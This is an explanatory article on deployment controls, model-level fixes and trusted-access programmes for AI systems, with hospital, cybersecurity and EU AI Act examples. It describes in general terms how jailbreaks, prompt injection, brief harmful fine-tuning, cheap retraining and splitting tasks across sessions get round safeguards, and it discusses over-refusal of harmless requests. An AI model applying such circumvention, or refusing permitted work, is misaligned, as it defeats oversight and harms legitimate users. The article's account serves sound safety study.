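# Deployment-specific controls for AI systems against misuse and malfunction

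## Where a control can be placed

Deployment-specific controls are limits and checks that an organisation places around an artificial intelligence (AI) system in a particular use. They determine who may use the system and for what, which data and tools it can reach, and what happens to its answers before anyone acts on them. For example, a hospital may require doctors to take a course before they can log in to an AI assistant, and a bank may let its chatbot look up a balance but not move money.

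Most of the AI systems covered here use large language models, programs that produce text in response to the text they receive. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The organisation that trains a model is its developer. An organisation that uses the model in a product or operation is a deployer, and one company can be both.

A model-level fix changes the training or the weights, so it applies wherever the model is used. A deployment control is a limit or check around a model in one product, organisation or setting. A downstream defence protects the place where harm would occur, and it works whether or not anyone used AI. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message no matter who or what wrote it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts its members' safety measures into five groups, which fit this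 scheme. Limiting what a model can do and training it to behave well are model-level fixes. Detecting bad use and restricting access are mostly deployment controls. The fifth group is help that developers give to governments and others who build downstream defences.

### One request in a hospital

Duke University Health System in North Carolina runs Scout, an assistant that searches and summarises patients' records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 months of its use. A doctor opens a patient's chart and types an instruction such as "summarize this admission". Scout searches the patient's notes, test results and medications and passes what it finds to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which Duke pays for through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The doctor typically gets a summary about 40 seconds later, with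 each claim linked to the note or result it is based on.

The earliest place for a control is the model itself. OpenAI chose the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests before the doctor typed anything. Those choices affect every customer, but OpenAI had to make them without knowing who would ask or why. For example, the Frontier Model Forum points out that the biology knowledge that lets a model help develop vaccines could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen, and that removing all such material from the training data would severely weaken the model for legitimate work.

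The request then passes through the service that sells access to the model. The company running it can examine the text going in and out, compare traffic from many customers, block an answer or close an account. Safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, do much of this work by judging whether a request or answer belongs to a restricted category. People handle some of the rest. On Azure, authorised Microsoft employees review flagged content that the automated check could not settle. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of policy, enforcement and threat intelligence staff at the company who serve the same purpose. These people lack the hospital's context. An anaesthetist and somebody with a stolen password may ask about the lethal dose of a sedative in identical words.

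Duke's own product, Scout, is where the two can be told apart. The in-house team that built and operates it, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, can see which employee is asking about which patient. Each task covers a single chart, and Scout keeps no memory between tasks. In July 2026 Duke opened Scout to 8,306 staff accounts and required each user to complete a course of about 11 minutes first. Duke's information security office had reviewed the system before then. Testers tried and failed to extract data across patients, and Microsoft's monitoring software raised alerts on their jailbreaks (inputs meant to get a system to give help that its safeguards should block). The office also found weaknesses, which the team fixed before the wider launch. For example, an early standalone version had relied on the hospital's record system to decide which patients a user could look up, and made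 no check of its own.

A deployer can also correct the behaviour of a model it cannot retrain. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model occasionally misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers familiar with the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke rewrote the task so that the model copied medication details word for word and did not calculate doses. By June the rule was also in Scout's system prompt, the instructions sent with every request, so it covered all users. No faulty summary had entered a patient's chart. The model's weights did not change, so another hospital using the same model would have to find the problem itself.

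The doctor reading the summary has knowledge that nobody earlier in the chain has, including direct knowledge of the patient, and can open the cited note, correct the draft or discard it. How much protection this gives depends on how many errors reach the doctor and how closely the doctor checks. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) analysed 719 summaries from ChatEHR, a similar assistant at Stanford. They estimated an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim. Stanford tells users in a training video to verify answers before relying on them, but only about 5% of users send feedback on what they find.

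The last place for a control is just before an error reaches the patient. A pharmacist who questions an unusual dose protects the patient without needing to know whether an AI system was involved, and hospitals had such checks long before they had language models. But an organisation does need to know if it is to learn from its mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found this problem in US veterans' hospitals, where staff could enter clinical information and their own instructions into two general-purpose chat tools. The inspectors searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. The hospitals had no way to identify records made with AI, so there may have been no errors, or errors may have occurred without being connected to AI.

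The same hospitals were testing a purpose-built tool that listens to consultations and drafts notes. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had classed it as high-impact, which required testing before use, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. The department had not classed the chat tools that way, and its AI leaders compared them to search engines. But the VA Office of Inspector General counted 79 clinical instructions among the 135 that staff had shared with one another for the chat tools, including 56 for writing notes. Much the same work was therefore subject to a full set of deployment controls in one product and few in another. The department has since promised guidance on clinical use of the chat tools, with a target date of April 2027.

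### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse is a person using an AI system to cause harm, while a malfunction is the system causing harm that no user intended. An employee who searched a neighbour's records through Scout would be misusing it, whereas the wrongly added doses were a malfunction.

Misuse and malfunction need different controls because attackers adapt. Someone who meets a refusal can reword the request, divide it into innocent-looking steps or open another account. Faults don't adapt, so Duke's rule against calculating doses should work as well next month as it does today, provided that the model, the records and the doctors' habits stay much the same. For the same reason, testing on a representative sample of ordinary cases gives a reasonable estimate of how often a fault will recur, while testing by attack covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. Bengio, Clare and colleagues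 (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report* that monitoring and filtering during deployment can prevent many kinds of unintentional harm but are weaker against attacks designed to make them fail.

The attacker may be someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and an AI system that reads it follows them as if they came from the user. This looks like a malfunction to the user, but the attacker can revise the text and try again, so a remedy designed for ordinary faults may not last.

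A fault can still do a lot of damage if it recurs. Scout handled 80,465 tasks during the study, so an error in one task out of a thousand would have occurred about 80 times, mostly with different patients and doctors. Few of those doctors would have seen it often enough to suspect a pattern. Finding the pattern requires central records. Duke gives each saved, reusable task an identifier and logs every use with its response, so the team can trace the users a defect may have affected.

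Some controls work against both misuse and malfunction. Confining a task to one patient's chart limits what a snooping employee can collect at once and keeps a faulty search from mixing two patients' histories. Other controls do little against one of the two. For example, a course on checking citations helps a careful doctor catch mistakes but does nothing to stop someone from stealing records.

A better model can reduce malfunctions more than adjustments around it. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) compared seven versions of Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. They ran each version on 823 cases and scored the results against detailed criteria, most of which clinicians had written. The original version and three successors with revised instructions and data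 formats all had median scores between 83% and 84%. The next version used newer models and reached about 95%, and the two after it stayed there. This result from one product does not settle whether to fix the model or its surroundings first, but it does show that a deployer's choice of model is a safety decision. A new model may also bring new faults, so Stanford repeats the tests on its automated ChatEHR tasks whenever an underlying model changes.

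### Models that anyone can download

A developer can screen requests only if they pass through its service. Requests to an open-weight model can bypass that service, because the developer has published the weights and anyone can download, run and alter them.

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn installed DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on a single server in its own data centre. DeepSeek receives none of the requests, so only the hospital can block them or suspend users. The hospital's compliance department concluded that under the European Union's AI Act the hospital was a deployer, not a provider. Its technicians cut the system off from outside networks and added a mechanism that shuts the software down if a forbidden connection becomes possible.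 Staff must pass a course before logging in, and the hospital may keep their chats for no more than 30 days. During a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists, monitoring detected no outside connections.

For Bonn, open weights meant more control, because patients' data never left the building. But a fraudster who downloads the same model can leave out the controls and undo the developer's safety training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to do this. The developer cannot take the model back either. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but determined users will find copies elsewhere, and nobody can make them install a corrected version. They estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. The only remaining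 protections against a capable person running such a model in private are whatever the developer did before release to keep harmful material out of the model, and defences at the place where the harm would occur.

### Judging a control

Any control that sorts acceptable cases from unacceptable ones makes two sorts of error. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive, 10 of them harmful, and that the operator can choose between two settings of an imaginary filter:

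| Setting | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 1 | 50 | 940 |
| Lenient | 6 | 4 | 10 | 980 |

The strict setting misses only one harmful request, but 50 of its 59 flags fall on people who have done nothing wrong. The lenient setting wrongly flags far fewer people but misses four harmful requests. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when harmful requests are rarer. If only one request in the thousand were harmful, the strict setting would still raise about 50 false alarms and catch at most one harmful request. Which setting is better depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends the request to a reviewer, but a patient could die if it makes the system refuse an emergency doctor's question about an overdose.

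Besides raising false alarms, a control can use up most of the time an AI system saves. Radiologists in the Bonn pilot saw great promise in having the model assign diagnostic codes, but a person had to check the codes, and the radiologists found that this saved little time over looking them up by hand.

A control with a well-chosen threshold can still fail if it runs at the wrong time. Scout has a check meant to stop it from giving answers without supporting evidence. In May 2026 Duke's team found that the check ran only once, and too early, so if a search failed partway, Scout could in principle give an answer without evidence. They moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer and added two tests to run before every new release.

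A control should be judged by what it catches, what burdens it imposes, how it fails, and how well all this has been measured. Such measurements are often sparse. Bengio and colleagues say the evidence on how safeguards perform across real-world uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Yeh and colleagues studied Scout at a hospital that logs every task and could count Scout's users day by day, but they had no complete record of incidents, and their study did not establish what effect Scout had on safety.

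## What changing the model can and cannot fix

A developer who fixes a model fixes it for every deployer, including those who would never have added a control of their own. How long the fix lasts depends largely on when in training the developer makes it. A language model first goes through pretraining, where it gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, then shape how it answers. Developers filter data before pretraining and apply refusal training and unlearning during fine-tuning.

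### Refusal training

To train a model to refuse, developers collect requests it should turn down, pair each with a suitable refusal and fine-tune the model on the pairs. They also include ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. In another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The Frontier Model Forum lists both methods among the common measures.

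Refusal training is cheap compared with pretraining, but it can lead the model to refuse harmless requests. A security analyst who asks how a piece of malware spreads may get the same refusal as someone who wants to spread it. Anthropic acknowledges that safety training can make a model less useful by making it refuse more tasks.

When a model is trained to refuse a question, the knowledge needed to answer it stays in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, relays the view that safety fine-tuning often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. That would explain why jailbreaks can get the model to answer, and why fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the safety training.

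### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. In one widely used method, the developer chooses one set of texts on the subject the model should forget and another set on material it should retain. The developer then trains the model further, pushing its internal activity on the first set towards random noise while keeping its activity on the second set steady. Afterwards the model does badly on the unwanted subject, and often somewhat worse than before on related ones.

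Retraining quickly begins to reverse the effect of filtering a model's training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and applied filtering to models of up to 1.8 billion weights. After retraining on medical papers, a model trained on filtered data began almost immediately to recover its ability to predict medical text. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may also use related material it still has to reconstruct removed facts.

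Retraining without hostile intent can also remove a safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a related technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of unwanted material, and found that fine-tuning the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled it. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to.

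### Filtering the training data

Filtering is meant to stop the model from learning the material at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to remove knowledge of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

Their filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, and could then run a classifier on the flagged documents to narrow down which to remove. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% in a smaller set used at the end of training. The milder version filtered the main set the same way but used the classifier on the smaller set, removing 5.0% of its documents. Running the classifier took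 less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it. The researchers saw no overall decline on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

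They then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, in 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier methods that are applied after pretraining. The encyclopedia articles that had undone circuit breaking had no effect on filtering.

But the filtered models could still answer questions well when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to provoke. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no particular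 knowledge to be rude or compliant.

Filtering does little to stop a determined person who has the weights, suitable data and the skill to use it, but it may stop many who lack the data or the skill. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and that someone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think getting good data would be harder, since the proxy documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing for somebody who already had suitable data.

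### Later tests of filtering

Maiwald and colleagues tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them for tasks like predicting what a mutation will do. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Performance on viral proteins fell, especially in the larger models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. However, retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The protection therefore depended almost entirely on whether an attacker could obtain the missing data.

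A more precise filter on training data removes more of the targeted knowledge for the same harm to nearby subjects. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse on biology and showed no visible loss in other subjects.

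Filtering might make refusals less accurate, because a model may need to know a subject to recognise a question about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model whose filter removed only medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model whose filter removed whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Two filters aimed at the same subject can therefore affect ordinary users very differently.

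Developers can also use the removed documents to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and then, every 50 steps of pretraining, inserted one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. At about 1 billion weights, retraining the model to match the medical performance of an unfiltered one took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by unlearning, and 2.09 million with this method. General performance hardly changed, although biology suffered somewhat more than under filtering alone. The twentyfold improvement is large, but 2 million tokens is still only about as much text as a few hundred research papers. The advantage grew with model size in the experiments, but nobody yet knows whether it would keep growing in models hundreds of times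 larger.

All these methods take knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as from attackers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. The method adds small modules to a model and arranges its training so that each module absorbs most of what the model learns about one subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Switching off a module leaves a model close to one that was never trained on that subject. One training run can therefore supply several versions, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. With a module off, a modest amount of retraining recovered about as little of the missing knowledge as it did in a filtered model. The developer could run the full version for people it has checked and a reduced one for everyone else, so this change to the model makes a deployment control possible. The largest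 model tested had 5 billion weights.

### Training away faults

Unwanted knowledge matters mostly for misuse. Many malfunctions come from how a model behaves, and retraining to correct that behavior can help every honest user. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested such retraining on ten faults in small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included agreeing with a user's false belief, stating things the model internally represents as false, making claims that a source does not support, revealing personal information and following prompt injections. The other five were giving in to jailbreaks, seeking power, social bias, hiding uncertainty and exploiting loopholes in a task.

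AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score from a separate evaluator. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five public tests of the fault, and the evaluator rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the fault.

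The improvements carried over to a test that the agents had never seen, to nearly all of a set of simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked against a single test, the result did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

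These results make retraining look like a good first remedy for a common fault for which good tests exist. We can infer less from them about faults peculiar to one workplace. No public test is likely to cover how the doctors at Duke write out drug doses, so the team there had to find and contain that error itself. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks, and their methods may have damaged abilities that they did not measure. A fault that is 26% of the way to being fixed will still produce many errors for a deployer to catch.

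### The phishing email

More training does not help when the model never sees what makes a request harmful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

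A phishing email might tell the recipient that a project deadline is close and ask them to follow a link. Colleagues send each other messages like this every day. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. The attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because nothing in the request breaks a rule. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write any emails.

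Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in disinformation. Somebody could ask a model to summarise true news stories and then add a misleading frame, even if the model never wrote a false sentence. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. On biological weapons, they argue that the information is already on the internet and that the hard part is the practical work. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about general biology. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email filters.

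Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as well, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nude images, because that inconveniences legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would. They also limit their claim mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection.

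Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Choosing between them takes judgement, and O'Keefe considers blanket statements against either unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call safety training useless, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. O'Keefe and the pair differ over how often safety training is the right place to start.

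### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for a developer's work on a model's general abilities and safeguards, and "downstream" for the safety analysis of a whole system in the place where people will use it. The controls a humanoid robot needs, for example, depend on where it works. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to disable the robot before they approach.

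McDermid and colleagues still see value in upstream work. A developer's tests can show how a model tends to fail, and the downstream engineer can then ask whether that failure would hurt anyone in a particular setting. They also note that engineers in some fields aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, whereas jailbreak attempts in tests at the time often had success rates in the tens of percent. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the system can do once jailbroken. Training data also matters downstream. Two models trained on the same data may share blind spots, so a deployer who uses one to check the other may get less protection than expected.

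### Which harms depend on context

The phishing argument applies well to any request whose harmless and harmful versions look the same. Homework is another example. A model cannot tell from an essay question whether a student or a teacher is asking, and filtering out dangerous knowledge would not help, because writing an essay requires none.

Misuse is easier for a model to recognise when the model does more of the job. Someone who asks an agent (an AI system that acts through tools) to build a fake login page, write the email and send it to a thousand people has given it enough context to recognise the fraud, so a model trained to refuse could do so with good reason. But a careful attacker would split the work across separate sessions to hide that context, so refusal would mainly stop careless attackers.

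At the other extreme, a sexual image of a child is harmful in any context, and a developer loses nothing of value by removing a model's ability to produce it or training the model to refuse. Memorised copyrighted text is a less clear case than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, since a writer might ask for a passage from their own book, or a critic might want to quote a few lines. But refusing to print whole chapters inconveniences few people.

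A model may also have the context and still not act on it. In a 2026 replay by the UK AI Security Institute, telling a model that the target of its attack was a real person did not make it attack less often. When more information doesn't help, either the developer has to change how the model behaves or the deployer has to limit what it can reach.

Dangerous biology falls between these cases. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most of the questions are ordinary, but their claim that a model adds little to what is already on the internet has become harder to defend. O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic tightened its protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain biological weapons. The most specialised knowledge is useful to a fairly small number of legitimate researchers, and failing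 to block a dangerous request could be catastrophic, so there is a good case for withholding this knowledge from the general public even if that means blocking many harmless requests. For those researchers, the missing context is mostly who they are and where they work, which the organisation providing the model can check.

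## Restricting who may use a system and for what

An organisation can settle some questions about who may use an AI system, and for what, before anyone types a request. It can write rules into its contracts, so that a customer who breaks them may lose access or be sued. It can also build restrictions into the service, by checking who its customers are and unlocking some functions only for those who pass. Governments can ban particular uses of AI or attach duties to them.

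One person may face all of these restrictions at once. A penetration tester breaks into a company's systems, with the company's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A tester who uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has to obey the law on computer crime and follow Anthropic's usage policy, the list of forbidden uses that every customer accepts. Claude may also refuse to help with parts of the job until Anthropic has checked the tester's employer. The usage policy can forbid things that happen long after an answer has left Anthropic's service, but it only deters people who keep their promises or expect to get caught. An identity check can stop people who lie, but only at the point when they try to get access.

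### Applying for trusted access

Trusted access means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. It suits cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work for this reason, though they still review code and help patch known flaws. Professionals who need more help can apply to the programme. Its current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

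The applicant first picks a tier. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that reported flaws are real. Red Team Access is for teams whose main job is attacking systems with the owner's permission. Specialized Access is for teams that do this to power grids, flight operating systems or the networks that move money between banks. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. An organisation applies once, through one of its administrators.

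Anthropic then checks identity. An individual needs a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

Establishing an applicant's purpose takes more evidence. Every applicant describes the work, and applicants for Red Team Access must also document it. An established testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has done such work in the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, the US government takes part in the review, and applicants must explain what work they cannot do with Red Team Access.

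An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for turning organisations away. Anthropic considers whether the model's abilities might leak to other users, and whether somebody could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Anyone who steals a verified user's login also gets that user's extra permissions, so every tier requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. Programs that connect to the model often identify themselves with a secret code called an API key, which customers must replace at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and prohibit long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled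 devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

On most products, approval takes effect only once an administrator assigns it to a particular group of users. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people and Specialized Access up to 25. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the access everywhere until it is back within the limit. The classifiers that enforce the tiers permit more security work for the approved group, but safeguards in other fields, such as biology, do not change. Some activities, including extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage, remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block work that a tier allows.

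Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications within two days, which could help a company that has just discovered a break-in. It aims to review Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. Specialized Access has no target review time.

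### One task at three levels

OpenAI's programme has a similar structure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels in May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Members of Trusted Access for Cyber got the same model with classifiers that blocked security work less often. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The top level combined a change to the model with a deployment control on who could use it.

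OpenAI illustrated the levels with a software flaw that was already public. The user asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit it, which defenders use to confirm that a repair worked. At the standard level, the system either flagged the conversation or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding affected software. At the trusted level, the model wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

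The user then asked to run the attack against a live system at a given internet address. The model at the trusted level declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the software for the attack and tested it on the practice server.

Nothing in that last request showed that the system's owner had agreed to the test. OpenAI relied on vetting the user in advance and monitoring for misuse. But permission to attack a system applies only to that system and usually for an agreed period, so even a tester with excellent credentials may have permission for one address and not for the next. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

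Trusted members still could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems. From June 2026 OpenAI also required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection, while organisations could attest that they already had it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

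### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations must apply to use it.

The arrangement began with a much tighter restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that neither Anthropic nor, to the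 company's knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, about two months after the first announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted the speed of the change. The new safeguards sent some risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. A security analyst whose harmless question triggered the safeguards could therefore still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

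Test scores give some idea of how much stricter safeguards limit a model's usefulness to ordinary users. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on a coding test, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. For the 5.2 versions, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The effect could be much larger for someone who works entirely in a restricted field.

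Anthropic has since reduced some of the false positives. It reports that its revised biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology remained off limits. In cybersecurity, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of that drop came from a rule change that let Fable look for software flaws, though not write attacks that exploit them. Both percentages compare new safeguards with old ones, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the system still blocks or how many harmful ones it misses.

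Professional biologists have had to wait longer for access than security teams. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development, leaving those researchers with its Opus models. It had already enrolled the first participants in a separate program developed with the US government, now called the Life Sciences Verification Program, and has recently invited other researchers to apply. Members get Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research, but restrictions in other fields still apply. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and reviews their biosafety and security controls. It concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

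These programmes give AI companies some power over which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, a business that used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. A small firm without certificates or a long record may have more trouble qualifying than a large one, even if its work is just as useful.

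Nobody outside the companies can tell how often that happens. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, but neither company has published how many applicants it has accepted and rejected, how many rejected applicants were legitimate, or how often verified users have misused their access. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how well the checks separate defenders from attackers.

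### Limits set by law

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act (2024) depend on a system's purpose. A water company that uses a language model to draft newsletters has few duties under the Act. If it used the same model to monitor pipe pressure and prevent a dangerous failure, it would probably be operating a high-risk system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Safety components are those that protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, excluding tools used only to protect against cyberattacks.

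The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A water company that turns a general-purpose tool into a safety component can also become subject to the provider's duties.

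The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For now, the water company has to rely on older safety law and its own rules.

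Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, whatever their customers do with the models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also imposes transparency duties. Anthropic says that the Act and a related code of practice required it to put an invisible watermark in text from its newer models and provide a way to detect it.

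The law can also restrict who gets a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as *Lawfare* recounted that October. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for US organisations that the government had approved.

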